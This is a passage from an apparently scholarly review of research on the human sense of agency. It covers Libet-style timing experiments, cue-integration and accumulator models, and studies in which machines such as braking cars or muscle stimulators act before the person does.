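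*Scientific Challenges to Free Will and Moral Responsibility* describes the experiment as much discussed and places it among work suggesting that the experience of acting is sometimes an illusion. But the experiment produced few usable scores, because the confederate could not always force the stop. There were only 27 to 40 for each timing, and only eight students had usable scores for all four timings. The scores are also hard to interpret, because students rated even their free stops at only 56. A score of 52 for a forced stop may therefore mean that they couldn't tell who had stopped the cursor, rather than that they felt they had done it themselves.

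Some philosophers object that the students really were moving the board. They may have felt that their hands contributed to a joint action, which is different from feeling that a thought caused something they took no part in.

In *Vicarious Agency*, Wegner, Sparrow and Winerman (2004) avoided this problem by having participants watch someone else's arms. Each participant faced a mirror with their own arms hidden under a smock. A helper stood behind them, out of sight, and reached forward so that the helper's arms appeared where the participant's should be. The helper followed recorded instructions, such as to wave, which some participants also heard.

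In the first experiment, participants who heard the instructions rated their control over the arms at 3.00 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2.05 for those who heard nothing. In the second, matching instructions raised the rating to 2.46, from 1.74 for participants who heard none. Those who heard the wrong instructions gave about the same rating as those who heard none, at 1.77. The third experiment, with 123 students, varied the timing and the participants' own movements.

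| What the participant heard and did | Felt control (1–7) |
|---|---|
| Heard nothing | 1.82 |
| Heard each instruction 3 seconds after the helper | 1.71 |
| Heard it at the same time as the helper | 2.02 |
| Heard it 3 seconds before the helper | 2.55 |
| Heard it at the same time and made a small matching movement | 2.87 |
| Heard it at the same time and tapped their legs | 2.32 |

All these averages are below the midpoint of the scale, so hearing the instructions gave people only a slight feeling of control. In the third experiment, participants who heard the instructions at the same time as the helper scored 0.2 points above those who heard nothing. The difference became clear when the researchers combined all four groups that heard the instructions in time.

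The researchers worried that participants might be guessing which answer was wanted, so in the second experiment they also measured how much participants sweated when the helper snapped a rubber band against the helper's own wrist. After the arm movements, participants who had heard matching instructions still reacted strongly to the snap, while the others reacted less. However, the strength of this reaction did not correlate with how much control people reported.

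In *Ageing and agency*, Cioffi, Cocchini and colleagues (2017) repeated the basic result in two small experiments. In the first, young adults rated their control at 3.36 when the instructions matched the movements and 1.39 when they did not. The second gave nearly the same figures. Knowing another person's goal may work in a similar way. In *Knowing the intention behind limb movements of a partner increases embodiment*, two people shared a virtual body and each controlled one arm. They felt more agency over their partner's arm when they shared a goal or could see what the partner was reaching for.

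Supervisors often know in advance what a machine will do, so they can meet the conditions of priority and consistency without touching anything. Exclusivity is harder to meet because the machine is an obvious alternative cause. Wegner and Wheatley describe experiments in which a confederate's fingers rested on a participant's while the participant answered easy questions by pressing keys. The participants believed they were sensing the confederate's muscle movements, and they answered 87% of the questions correctly. The confederate could not hear the questions, but the participants gave the confederate 37% of the credit for influencing the answers. If people share the credit for their own key presses with an idle partner, they may easily give a working machine all the credit for its actions.

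### How an easy choice adds to the feeling of control

A comparator can produce a sense of agency only once the result of an action arrives. Chambon and colleagues review evidence that some of this sense arises earlier, while the person is choosing what to do.

In an experiment by Wenke and colleagues, participants pressed a left or right key to match an arrow. Just before this arrow appeared, another one pointing the same way or the opposite way flashed too briefly for them to notice. A colour appeared after each key press, and participants later rated how much control they had over the colours. They felt more control over colours that followed a key press in the same direction as the hidden arrow.

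A matching hidden arrow probably affected the ratings by making the key press easier to choose. The arrows did not make the colours any easier to predict, so a better match between prediction and outcome cannot explain the ratings. Participants never consciously saw the arrows, so a conscious thought about the action cannot explain the ratings either. *Time for Action* cites a study with similar results using visible arrows.

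Participants also responded faster after matching arrows, so they might have been judging control from their speed. Chambon and Haggard tested this by changing the timing so that matching arrows slowed people down. Participants also made more errors on these trials, but they still felt more control. In a later brain-scanning study, activity in the angular gyrus, towards the back of the brain, varied with felt control at the moment of choosing, before any colour appeared.

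Participants had the same actual control over the colours in both conditions, so the extra control they felt was an illusion. Chambon and colleagues suggest that this illusion is useful, because people usually find it easy to choose what to do in familiar situations, where they also tend to get the result they want.

Pagliari and colleagues cite an experiment in which people felt the strongest agency when they had the most options and the weakest when they had only one. A system that gives its supervisor a single option to approve might therefore make the decision easy but leave them feeling little control. When the machine makes the choice itself, the supervisor may not experience choosing at all.

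### Weighing the evidence

These findings are hard to explain with a theory in which the brain relies on a single source of information. Moore and Fletcher (2012), in *Sense of agency in health and disease*, propose that the brain combines evidence about agency much as it combines sight and touch. When people look at and hold an object to judge its size, they rely mostly on sight, but they rely more on touch when the object is harder to see.

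The most reliable way to combine such estimates is a weighted average, in which the weight of each cue depends on its precision, the inverse of its variance:

Ŝ = Σ wᵢSᵢ, where wᵢ = (1/σᵢ²) / Σⱼ(1/σⱼ²)

Here Sᵢ is the estimate from cue *i*, σᵢ² is its variance, and wᵢ is its weight. The weights add up to 1.

An invented example shows how this works for agency. Let 1 mean "me" and 0 mean "machine". A driver presses the brake as the car begins to brake by itself. Her motor signals point to 1 with a variance of 1, and a dashboard message points to 0 with a variance of 0.25. The precisions are 1 and 4, so the weights are 0.2 and 0.8:

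Ŝ = (0.2 × 1) + (0.8 × 0) = 0.2

She mostly credits the car. If she had not moved her foot, there would be no motor cue, so the dashboard message would have a weight of 1 and the estimate would fall to 0. But she would also have nothing to check the message against, so if it wrongly reported that she had braked, the estimate would be 1.

Moore and Fletcher favour a Bayesian version of the theory, which also includes what the person expected beforehand. If *A* means "I am the agent", *M* is the motor cue and *O* is the outside cue, then:

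p(A | M, O) ∝ p(M | A) × p(O | A) × p(A)

The last term, p(A), is the person's belief, before considering the cues, that they caused the event. A driver whose car nearly always brakes before she does would start with a low value. The formula also assumes that the cues are independent once the cause is fixed, but Moore and Fletcher warn that this does not always hold. A dashboard message and a warning chime might come from the same computer, so treating them as independent would count one error twice.

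The meaning of the weighted average is less clear for agency than for size. Sight and touch estimate the same length in the same units. An agency estimate of 0.2 could mean that the driver takes a fifth of the credit for stopping the car, or that she thinks there is a 20% chance she stopped it. Researchers using the theory need to settle which of these a rating measures.

Some evidence fits the cue integration theory. Moore and Fletcher cite an experiment in which showing people the result of a movement in advance affected temporal binding, an indirect measure of agency, more when the movement was involuntary. They also cite a study of seven patients undergoing brain surgery, in which strong stimulation of one area made patients feel that they had moved when they had not, and stimulation of another made them move without feeling it. Neither the comparator nor Wegner's theory easily explains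 why patients felt a movement that hadn't happened, because there was no movement to compare with a prediction or attribute to a thought. Cue integration can explain it if the intention to move was a strong enough cue by itself.

In *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015) asked 17 students to steer a moving dot into a square using two keys. The dot responded after a delay of 100, 400 or 700 milliseconds. On half the trials, the computer secretly ignored many key presses that would have turned the dot away from the square. With the longer delays, students felt more in control when the computer did this, even though it carried out fewer of their commands.

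The researchers conclude that when people cannot easily connect their actions to the results, they judge their control by how well they are doing. At the shortest delay, the help did not change how much control the students felt, as cue integration would predict if the motor cue was still reliable. But the help did not make them faster at that delay either, so they may have felt no more control because their performance had not improved.

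Studies of ageing show how easily cue integration can explain a result after the fact. Cioffi and colleagues found that hearing the instructions had less effect on older adults' felt control over the helper's arm. The older adults were also better at sensing their heartbeat and the position of their fingers, so the researchers suggest that older people rely more on internal cues. *How aging shapes our sense of agency* suggests instead that reduced sensitivity makes older people rely less on outside cues. Both explanations fit the formula because the weights depend only on the cues' relative precision. Moore and Fletcher accept that their evidence is indirect and propose testing the theory by varying the reliability of two agency cues separately.

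### When the machine does what the supervisor was about to do

The accounts make different predictions about the driver behind the van. Suppose she has decided to brake but has not started moving her foot when the car brakes for her. The comparator account predicts little or no feeling of agency, because there is no motor command to compare with the result. If her foot were already moving, the car would slow slightly earlier than her brain predicted, and she might still feel some agency. An account based on comparing the result with her goal predicts that she would feel agency in either case, because the car did what she wanted. But people do not feel that they caused every event they wanted, and the participants in Schreiner's experiments always made a movement of their own.

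In Wegner's theory, she meets the conditions of priority and consistency, so whether she feels that she stopped the car depends on exclusivity. If she is hardly aware that the car can brake by itself, she may feel that she stopped it. If a loud chime announces the automatic braking, she probably won't. An easy decision to brake could also add to her feeling of control, although people in the hidden-arrow experiments always carried out the action they had chosen.

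Cue integration predicts that the sense of agency varies by degree. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that her intention points to "me" with a variance of 0.5, and she has no motor cue. A clear dashboard message with a variance of 0.25 gives an estimate of 0.33. If the message is vague, with a variance of 1, the estimate rises to 0.67, so she would take twice as much credit with no more control.

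An experiment could help separate these accounts by having the car brake just before or just after the driver decides to brake, but always before she moves. The comparator predicts no difference, since she has issued no command in either case. Wegner's theory predicts a stronger sense of agency when her decision comes first, as long as the car is not too obvious a cause. Cue integration predicts the same, but the difference should shrink as the car signals more clearly that it is braking. Researchers would need to know, to within a fraction of a second, when the driver decided.

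## When people think they decided to act

To find out when someone decided to move, psychologists usually ask the person to watch a clock. Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983) used this method in *Time of Conscious Intention to Act in Relation to Onset of Cerebral Activity* to compare when a person first feels the intention to move with when the brain begins to prepare for the movement.

For the second moment, they used the readiness potential, a slow change in scalp voltage that can begin a second or more before a self-initiated movement. Other brain activity hides it in a single recording, so researchers line up many recordings at the moment of movement and average them.

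### Libet's clock

Six right-handed college students took part, but one student's brain recordings were mostly unusable, so the main results come from five. Each student lay back in a chair about two metres from a small round screen. A spot of light moved clockwise around the screen's edge like a second hand, but it completed a circle in 2.56 seconds, so each "second" on the dial lasted about 43 milliseconds.

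After a tone, the student relaxed, looked at the centre of the screen and let the spot complete one circle. Then, whenever they felt like it, they quickly bent the fingers or wrist of their right hand. In most sessions, the researchers told students to let the urge come by itself, without planning when to move. Electrodes on the forearm recorded when the muscle became active, and the researchers used that moment as time zero.

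Within a few seconds, the student reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move, a report called the W judgement. In some sessions, students read the position off the dial. In others, they said whether the spot had stopped before or after the position they remembered. The two methods gave similar results.

Each series had 40 trials. In some series, students instead reported when they became aware of actually moving. In others, they kept still and reported when they felt a faint pulse on the back of the hand, which came at unpredictable times. The researchers knew exactly when each pulse occurred, so they could measure how accurately each student read the clock.

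On average, students reported wanting to move 204 milliseconds before the muscle became active. They placed the movement itself 86 milliseconds before the muscle became active, before there was any movement to feel. Libet and colleagues suggested that the students were aware of the brain's outgoing command. Students also placed the pulse 47 milliseconds too early. Subtracting that error puts the reported wish to move, called the W judgement, at about 150 milliseconds before the muscle activity.

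The readiness potential usually began much earlier:

- In 20 series, students described every movement as spontaneous and the main rise began about 535 milliseconds before the muscle activity, or roughly 340 milliseconds before the W judgement.
- In 12 series, students had planned some of the movements, and the rise began more than a second before the muscle activity.
- In the remaining five series, all spontaneous, the rise began only 87 milliseconds before the W judgement. But when the researchers used the area under the curve to find the start, the gap grew to 334 milliseconds.

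Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain can start a spontaneous voluntary movement before the person is aware of intending it. They allowed that people might consciously control actions they think about beforehand. They also proposed that a person could veto a movement in the 150 to 200 milliseconds between becoming aware of the urge and moving. Students said they had sometimes felt an urge and let it pass, but the researchers could only average recordings around a movement, so they had no readiness potential for those occasions.

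In three of the series, students also reported that a few of their movements had surprised them. They had felt no urge before those movements, so there was no intention whose time they could report.

### Noise that crosses a threshold

Researchers calculate a readiness potential by averaging only recordings that end in a movement. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012) argue in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement* that this selection alone can produce the potential's slow build-up. In their model, activity in the brain's movement system fluctuates constantly, and the person moves when it happens to cross a threshold.

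The model is a leaky stochastic accumulator, which adds up its inputs while steadily losing part of the total. *Nonstationary Stochastic Dynamics Underlie Spontaneous Transitions between Active and Inactive Behavioral States* identifies it as a biased Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, a standard equation for a quantity that fluctuates randomly around a level. Over a short time step Δt, the activity *x* changes as follows:

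x(t + Δt) = x(t) + (I − k·x(t))·Δt + c·√Δt·ξ

Here *I* is a constant push towards moving, which reflects the participant's knowledge that they are supposed to move at some point. The leak, *k*, drains more activity when *x* is higher. The last term is noise, where ξ is a new random number at each step, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and *c* sets how strongly it affects the activity. The participant moves when *x* reaches a threshold, θ.

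This example run uses the invented values I = 0.1, k = 0.5, c = 0.1 and θ = 0.3, with time in seconds. The activity starts at 0, and over the first few seconds the push raises it towards I/k = 0.2, where push and leak balance. Without noise, it would stay there, below θ, and the person would never move.

With noise, the activity typically wanders about 0.1 to either side of 0.2. Suppose it has reached 0.28, and each step lasts a hundredth of a second. In that step, the push and leak together lower it by only 0.0004, while the noise typically moves it 0.01 up or down. Two or three upward steps in a row will start a movement. If the steps go down, the person may wait several more seconds. This run might end after nine seconds and the next after four.

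If we line up a thousand runs at the moment they cross the threshold, we can average them going backwards in time. At the crossing, every run is at 0.3. A moment earlier, nearly all of them are slightly below it. Further back, some runs are high and others low, so the average falls towards 0.2. The result is a smooth curve that rises until the movement begins, although nothing special happened in any single run when the average started to rise. The readiness potential is a negative voltage, so the curve has the same shape as the recordings once it is turned upside down.

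On this account, the brain commits to moving when the activity crosses the threshold, so the start of the readiness potential does not mark the start of a decision. Schurger and colleagues place the end of the slow build-up about 150 milliseconds before the movement, close to when people say they felt the urge to move.

Libet and colleagues had considered a similar objection. They replied that even if random activity had to reach a threshold, something must first bias it toward moving, and this bias would have to begin when the readiness potential does. In the accumulator model, no bias has to begin then, because the push toward moving is constant throughout the trial. The readiness potential's apparent starting point comes from the averaging.

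Schurger and colleagues tested the model on 16 people who performed Libet's task, 14 of whom had a usable readiness potential. They chose the model's settings to match how long participants waited before moving. With the same settings, the model closely reproduced the average readiness potential from 3 seconds to 0.15 seconds before the movement (r² = 0.96). This match is stronger evidence for the model because the researchers did not adjust it to the brain recordings, although a smooth rising curve is fairly easy to match.

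In their second, more demanding test, participants had to press the button immediately if they heard a click, which came on some trials. If activity fluctuates all the time, it should sometimes be close to the threshold when the click comes, and people should then respond faster. The recordings fit this prediction. In the half-second before the click, the voltage was more negative on trials with the fastest third of responses than on those with the slowest third. Participants could not have been preparing for the click, because they could not predict it, but some may have been about to press the button anyway, which would also have made them fast.

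Later work suggests that noise is only part of the explanation. In *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action* (Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues, 2018), participants waited for a target to appear and could choose to skip the wait. In a comparison condition, the researchers told them when to skip. Brain activity became more alike from trial to trial before both kinds of skip, but more so when participants chose the moment themselves. The accumulator model could reproduce this only with the added assumption that the noise decreases before a self-initiated action. The researchers take this as a sign of some consistent preparation. *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time, and Waiting Time* (Schurger, 2018) also revised the model's noise, because real brain activity is correlated with earlier activity.

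### How well Libet's numbers have held up

The accumulator model changes the interpretation of the readiness potential, but it does not change Libet's measurements. *A meta-analysis of Libet-style experiments* (Braun, Wessler and Friese, 2021) combined 43 studies with 804 participants to check those measurements. The table shows the meta-analysis's averages next to Libet's original figures. For the two intervals that involve brain activity, the original figures come from the 20 spontaneous series described above.

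| Interval | Libet and colleagues | Braun and colleagues | 95% confidence interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From start of brain activity to reported intention | 343 ms | 479 ms | 344 to 614 ms | 6 |
| From start of brain activity to muscle activity | 535 ms | 698 ms | 409 to 987 ms | 6 |
| From reported intention to muscle activity | 204 ms | 122 ms | 89 to 156 ms | 33 |
| Reported awareness of moving, relative to muscle activity | 86 ms before | 13 ms after | 1 to 24 ms after | 33 |
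| From reported intention to reported awareness of moving | 118 ms | 134 ms | 111 to 156 ms | 23 |

The order of events is largely the same as in the original experiment, except that awareness of moving now comes slightly after the muscle activity, as common sense would suggest. The averages in the table do not add up exactly because different sets of studies contributed to different rows.

The interval between the start of brain activity and the reported intention is the most debated and has the weakest support, with six studies and a total of 53 participants. Braun and colleagues found signs that studies with smaller effects were missing, and correcting for this reduced the estimate from 479 to 422 milliseconds. Another six studies had recorded brain activity without reporting when it began, and their authors did not supply the data.

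The result also depends on which brain signal researchers measure. Trevena and Miller used a version of the readiness potential that shows which hand is about to move. In their experiment, the time people gave for their intention to move came before this signal began.

The third row is the most relevant to supervisors because it concerns when people say they decided. It rests on far more data, but the studies disagree. Braun and colleagues estimate that 95% of comparable studies would have a true average between 257 milliseconds before the muscle activity and 12 milliseconds after it. Some of this variation comes from how researchers ask participants to report the time. Participants who used a mouse or keyboard placed their intention an average of 131 milliseconds before the muscle activity, compared with 56 milliseconds for those who answered aloud. Only six studies used spoken reports,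 so the size of this difference is uncertain.

The order of the questions can change the result even more. In experiments by Dominik and colleagues and by Sanford and colleagues, one group first did trials in which they reported when they became aware of moving, then trials in which they reported when they intended to move. Their answers resembled those of Libet's participants. A second group did the intention trials first, and placed intention and movement at about the same time. Perhaps people learn to distinguish the two moments only after the researcher has asked about both.

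Libet's own data contain a weaker version of this effect. His students reported that their intention came 240 milliseconds before the muscle activity in sessions that began with the movement question, and 191 milliseconds before it in the others. He considered this difference unimportant because the readiness potential started much earlier, but it matters more to someone who wants to know exactly when a person decided.

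### Events after the movement change the answer

People's reports of when they decided to act can shift with events that follow the movement, which should not happen if they noticed the moment of decision directly. In *We Infer Rather Than Perceive the Moment We Decided to Act*, Banks and Isham had participants make a simple movement whenever they chose, then played a beep 5 to 60 milliseconds later to suggest that the movement had only just happened. The later the beep came, the later participants said they had decided. At every delay longer than 5 milliseconds, the decision time they reported was after their muscles had begun to act.

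In a second experiment, participants watched their hand on video. When the researchers delayed the video by 120 milliseconds, participants reported deciding 44 milliseconds later than without the delay. Banks and Isham conclude that people work out when they decided largely from when they seem to have acted.

The second experiment suggests a more moderate reading, because the reported time of the decision moved by only 37% of the delay in the picture. If cue integration is a weighted average, participants gave the sight of their hand a weight of about 0.37 and the remaining weight to evidence the researchers had not delayed. That evidence could include the feel of the movement or some direct awareness of having decided. The beep and the delayed picture may also have affected how participants read the clock, rather than their sense of when they decided.

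Lau, Rogers and Passingham applied magnetic stimulation to the pre-supplementary motor area, a brain region involved in planning movements, either immediately after a spontaneous movement or 200 milliseconds later. The stimulation made participants report an earlier time for their intention and a later time for their movement. The intention had already led to the movement by then, so the stimulation must have affected how participants remembered or reconstructed the timing of the intention. If it had only disturbed how they read the clock, both reported times would probably have shifted in the same direction. The stimulation could still have distorted an accurate memory, so the result does not show that people normally construct the time from scratch.

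Bear and Bloom studied which option people believe they chose and when they believe they chose it. Participants saw five white circles and tried to pick one in their heads before a randomly selected circle turned red. They then said whether they had picked that circle, picked another, or run out of time. A choice made beforehand should match the red circle one time in five. When the circle turned red very soon, participants said they had picked it more often than one time in five. This excess disappeared with longer delays. Apparently, the red circle influenced some participants' choices, but they believed they had chosen before it turned red.

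Only the participant could observe these choices, so the result could have other explanations. A person who had not quite settled on a circle might have claimed the red one. A general habit of claiming the red circle would have appeared at every delay, but people may have been more tempted to claim it when they felt rushed. Either way, on some trials they were wrong to report that they had already chosen.

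Researchers can avoid relying on a later report by interrupting people while they wait to move. In *Probing for intentions*, 24 students waited about three seconds and then pressed the space bar whenever they wanted. On about half the trials, a tone sounded before they pressed, and they had to hold back the movement and say whether they had already been preparing it. The study concludes that the early part of the readiness potential does not reflect awareness of preparing to move.

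This method replaces a judgement about time with a yes-or-no question, which should be easier to answer. An earlier article with the same main title, *Probing for Intentions*, warns that the tone may disturb the process. The tone might, for example, speed up the brain signals the researchers are trying to observe, or prompt a person to notice an intention they would otherwise have missed.

### The last moment to stop

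Matsuhashi and Hallett used a tone to signal people to hold back a movement, and found that they could no longer do so from about 130 milliseconds before it began. Schultze-Kraft, Birman and colleagues (2015), in *The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements*, looked for this limit by having people play against a computer programmed to predict their movements from their brain activity.

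*The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, a review of the wider research programme, describes the game. Ten participants each had a button on the floor and a light on a screen. They won a point if they pressed the button with their foot while the light was green, and lost a point if they pressed it after the light turned red. In the first stage, the light turned red at random times. The researchers used recordings from this stage to train the computer to recognise brain activity that came before a movement. In the next two stages, the computer turned the light red when it predicted a movement.

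Participants won about two-thirds of the trials in the first stage, but only about one-third once the computer was predicting their movements. In roughly 20% of the later trials, they pressed the button despite the red light. In roughly 15%, the leg muscle became active but they stopped before pressing. In the rest, the light turned red and no movement followed.

These last trials are ambiguous because the person may have cancelled a movement, or the computer may have predicted one that was never coming. To tell these apart, the researchers had the computer make some predictions without turning the light red. On these trials, many predictions came more than 200 milliseconds before the muscle became active, and the person went on to move. When the light did turn red that early, people hardly ever moved, so it seems they were cancelling. The ambiguous trials also showed a second sign of movement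 preparation, a change in the brain's rhythms, which was absent when the light had turned red at random.

People could therefore cancel a movement after the readiness potential had begun, up to about 200 milliseconds before muscle activity started. After this point of no return, they began to move despite the red light, but sometimes stopped before pressing the button. The limit varied between trials, and the researchers doubt that anyone could determine it for a single movement.

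Part of those 200 milliseconds is probably the time a person needs to see the light and react to it. We can therefore use the figure to judge how late a warning from outside can come, but not how late people can change their minds on their own, which Libet's veto would require.

Suppose the car begins to brake in the last fifth of a second before the driver behind the van starts to move her leg. She will probably begin to press the pedal anyway, because the car acted too late for her to call off her own movement. Her press shows that she was already responding to the van, not that she thought the car was braking too little or that she wanted to take over.

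*The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* uses the experiment to warn that a system acting on a prediction of someone's movement can respond sooner than the person would, but also takes away their chance to reconsider. The paper advises against triggering any critical action on the basis of such a prediction.

### How far to trust "I had already decided"

A driver who says "I had already decided when the car braked" is giving an estimate, and the experiments indicate roughly how wrong it may be. Libet's students used a dial to report when they felt the urge to move. Each student's reports, called W judgements, varied within a series with a standard deviation of about 60 to 150 milliseconds. Some of that variation is real, because the interval between urge and movement also varies, so the standard deviation is an upper limit on the random error.

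Other errors also push all of a person's answers in one direction. Changing the order of the questions moved the average in Libet's experiment by about 50 milliseconds, and a delayed view of the hand moved it by 44 milliseconds. Reporting aloud rather than with a mouse or keyboard was associated with a difference of 75 milliseconds. People cannot notice any of these shifts in their own reports. An error of 100 milliseconds in a single report would therefore be unremarkable, and an error of 200 milliseconds would be quite possible.

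In the opening timeline, the "almost together" driver decided 200 milliseconds before the car braked, but her report alone could not reliably establish that order. In the case where the machine acted first, the car braked half a second before she would have decided. Ordinary timing errors would seldom reverse so large a gap, but the braking itself might mislead her. It would show her which response the car had selected, much as the red circle marked one of the options, and she might sincerely remember having chosen that response first.

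These figures apply to simple movements that people report within seconds. A pilot who explains after landing when she decided to disconnect the autopilot also relies on an older memory and on her knowledge of how the flight turned out. Her decision may have formed over a minute, with no single moment to report. The experiments did not measure the error in such cases, and there is no reason to expect it to be as small as a fifth of a second.

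Sensor records of the driver's movements can sometimes show whether she decided to brake before the car began to slow. If her foot was already moving towards the brake by then, she had started to respond before the car did, whatever she remembers. If her foot moved only afterwards, the records can't settle the question, because she may have decided to brake but not yet begun to move.

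## When the machine moves first

In 1963, the neurophysiologist Grey Walter reportedly let patients control a slide projector with their brain activity without telling them. The patients had electrodes in the motor cortex, a part of the brain that sends out commands for movement. Each patient looked through a set of slides and pressed a button for the next one whenever they liked. The button was a dummy, and the projector advanced when the electrode picked up a kind of burst in brain activity that Walter suspected of starting the patient's movements.

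The patients got each slide when they wanted it, only sooner than usual, but the projector startled them because it seemed to anticipate what they were going to do. The slide changed when they were about to press the button but, as they described it, had not yet decided to. They then found themselves pressing it anyway, and worried that this would make the projector skip a slide.

The evidence for this story is thin. The philosopher Daniel Dennett tells it in his 1991 book *Consciousness Explained*, and he and Kinsbourne tell it in nearly the same words in a 1992 paper on the timing of conscious experience. The blog post *On free will-6* reproduces the passage from the book. Neither version gives the number of patients or how far the slide ran ahead of the button. The paper's only reference for the story is to a talk that Walter gave in Oxford. It is unclear whether he published the data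 or whether anyone has repeated the experiment.

Dennett and Kinsbourne attribute the patients' surprise to their expectations. Someone who decides to change a slide expects to see the new one after a certain delay, and is surprised if it appears early. They add that Walter apparently never ran the obvious next experiment of delaying the projector by different amounts until the effect disappeared. Even if that took a delay of 300 milliseconds, they argue, the result would show when people expect to see the slide, not when they consciously decided to change it. The unwanted button press also fits the later finding that people can no longer cancel a movement in roughly the last 200 milliseconds before it starts.

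If the story is true, a machine can act on a person's own intention but seem to act by itself because it acts too early. Later researchers measured how early the machine has to act for this to happen, but their machine moved the person's finger instead of a slide.

### How early is too early

The preemptive gain is how many milliseconds earlier an action happens when a machine triggers it than it would have if the person had acted alone. In the "almost together" case from the opening timeline, the car braked at 1.0 seconds and the driver's foot would have reached the brake at 1.1, a gain of 100 milliseconds. In the case where the car acted first, the gain was 800 milliseconds.

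In *Preemptive Action*, Kasahara, Nishida and Lopes (2019) produced such gains with electrical muscle stimulation, which passes a current through the skin to make a muscle contract. They placed electrodes on the forearms of 12 people, over a muscle that bends the ring finger. Each person held that finger above a touchscreen and had to tap a target as soon as it appeared. Without stimulation, participants took 267 milliseconds on average.

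On each trial, a single pulse came at a random moment between 200 milliseconds before the target and 400 milliseconds after it. Vibrating motors on the arm masked the tingling. After each tap, the participant rated it from 1 ("I did not do it") to 7 ("I did it"). Each person made 50 taps, for a total of 600. The researchers had excluded three more people because the current did not move their fingers precisely enough.

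When the pulse of current came between 100 milliseconds before the target and 250 milliseconds after it, the finger tapped about 42 milliseconds after the pulse, so the researchers could use the machine to produce almost any gain they wanted.

| Timing | Average rating (1–7) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Pulse within 10 ms of the target's appearance | 1.25 | 0.43 |
| Tap about 160 ms earlier than usual | 1.89 | 1.51 |
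| Tap 0 to 80 ms earlier than usual | 5.13 | 2.16 |
| Pulse 290 to 310 ms after the target | 6.81 | 0.39 |

The last row mostly describes unaided taps, which came 282 milliseconds after the target on average, before the pulse could have had any effect. The third row is more surprising, because people still took much of the credit even though the machine often tapped first. The standard deviation is large for a seven-point scale, so people probably felt fully responsible for some of these taps and hardly responsible for others.

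The participants' comments fit this. One said of the earliest pulses that "it moves before I do". Another noticed no stimulation on the taps they rated 7, although the machine had moved first on many of them.

Kasahara and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the ratings, after rescaling them to run from 0 to 1. If *g* is the preemptive gain in milliseconds and *A* is the rated agency, then:

A(g) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(g − g₀))), where k = 0.017 and g₀ = 77.6 ms

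Here g₀ is the gain at which agency falls to half the scale, and *k* sets how steeply it falls. The paper has a minus sign before *k*, which would make agency rise with the gain. The ratings fall as the gain rises, so the formula here reverses that sign.

| Preemptive gain | e^(k(g − g₀)) | Agency, 0–1 | Same value on the 1–7 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 0.27 | 0.79 | 5.7 |
| 80 ms | 1.04 | 0.49 | 3.9 |
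| 160 ms | 4.06 | 0.20 | 2.2 |

The time the machine saves is measured against a person's average reaction time. On trials where the person is slower than that average, a pulse that matches it still comes before they would have reacted. This helps explain why agency is only 0.79 even when the measured gain is zero.

The curve also accounts for only 56% of the variation in the ratings, and it hides differences between people. One participant's curve had a *k* of 0.033, so their agency ratings fell from three-quarters of the scale to one-quarter over about 67 milliseconds of extra gain. For another, with a *k* of 0.012, the same fall took about 183 milliseconds. The first participant said they had always been confident in their ratings, and the second said they had not.

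### Choosing 80 milliseconds

The researchers wanted a single setting that would give equal weight to speed and agency, and they chose a gain of 80 milliseconds. To find when to send the pulse, they took a usual reaction time of 280 milliseconds and subtracted the gain and the 40 milliseconds between pulse and tap:

280 − 80 − 40 = 160 ms after the target appears

The 80 milliseconds is the halfway point of the curve, rounded up, not a limit below which people keep their sense of agency. The curve is steepest there, and each further 10 milliseconds lowers the rating by about a quarter of a point on the seven-point scale. A setting that lowers the rating by half the scale compromises agency considerably, despite the subtitle's claim of faster reactions "Without Compromising Agency".

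In the second study, 12 new people did the same task under four conditions, with ten taps in each.

| The person's task | What the pulse did | When it came | Rated agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tap | Tingled without moving the finger | 160 ms after the target | 6.4 |
| Tap | Moved the finger | 160 ms after the target | Below the tingle condition, above the other two |
| Tap | Moved the finger | As the target appeared | Not significantly different from the relaxed condition |
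| Relax | Moved the finger | 160 ms after the target | 1.1 |

The pulse at 160 milliseconds made people faster than the tingle alone did, and they felt more agency than when the pulse came with the target. But they still felt significantly less agency than when they moved unaided.

For most of these people, the gain was probably well short of 80 milliseconds, because they were quicker than the calculation assumed, averaging 229 milliseconds in practice. If the researchers measured both averages in the same way, a tap at 200 milliseconds would have beaten the typical participant by only 29 milliseconds. The slowest participant, at 350 milliseconds, would have gained 150, and the fastest, at 180, would usually have tapped before the machine did. The second study therefore supports the general claim that later pulses feel better than very early ones, but it is a poor test of the 80-millisecond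 setting.

Kasahara and colleagues apply the curve to an existing device that helps people catch a falling pen. The device detects muscle activity in the person who drops the pen and closes the catcher's hand about 60 milliseconds later, which is about 190 milliseconds before the catcher would close it unaided. The catcher can still catch the pen if the hand closes at 200 milliseconds. Waiting until then would cut the gain to 50 milliseconds and, by their estimate, raise agency from 0.18 to 0.65. (The published values of *k* and g₀ give 0.13 and 0.62.) They did not build this version, but the same approach of acting as late as the task allows would suit many machines.

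### Having meant to do it

Timing alone cannot produce a sense of agency. Kasahara and colleagues told people to relax, then moved their fingers with the same current and at the same moment as in the 160-millisecond tapping condition. Agency ratings dropped almost to the bottom of the scale. The instruction itself may have determined these ratings, since people who have just agreed to do nothing are unlikely to say they caused the movement.

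That explanation works less well for the condition in which the pulse came with the target. These participants had meant to tap since the trial began, but they felt hardly more agency than people who were relaxing. Apparently, planning to tap when the target appeared was not enough, and they also needed time to see the target and start responding to it.

If a task allows only one response, the machine can never do the wrong thing. To study what happens when the machine can be wrong, researchers need trials on which the person decides not to move. In *Myo Action*, Tanaka, Hsu and colleagues (2026) ran such trials with 12 people. A green light meant "tap" and a red light meant "keep still", and each appeared on half the trials.

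The experiment compared two devices. One sent its pulse at a fixed time after the light, about 179 milliseconds on average, regardless of the light's colour. The other used an electrode over the finger muscle to detect the electrical activity that precedes a contraction, then added its own current to the same muscle less than a third of a millisecond later.

An outside current can speed up a movement that has already begun, because a muscle's electrical activity starts tens of milliseconds before the muscle produces much force. The nervous system tends to activate small, slow fibres before large, fast ones, but the current activates both together, so the force builds up sooner. In a simple reaction task without red lights, people responded in 175 milliseconds with this device and 199 without it.

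The next table shows the results with both lights. Participants rated how much they felt in control of their action, from 1 to 7.

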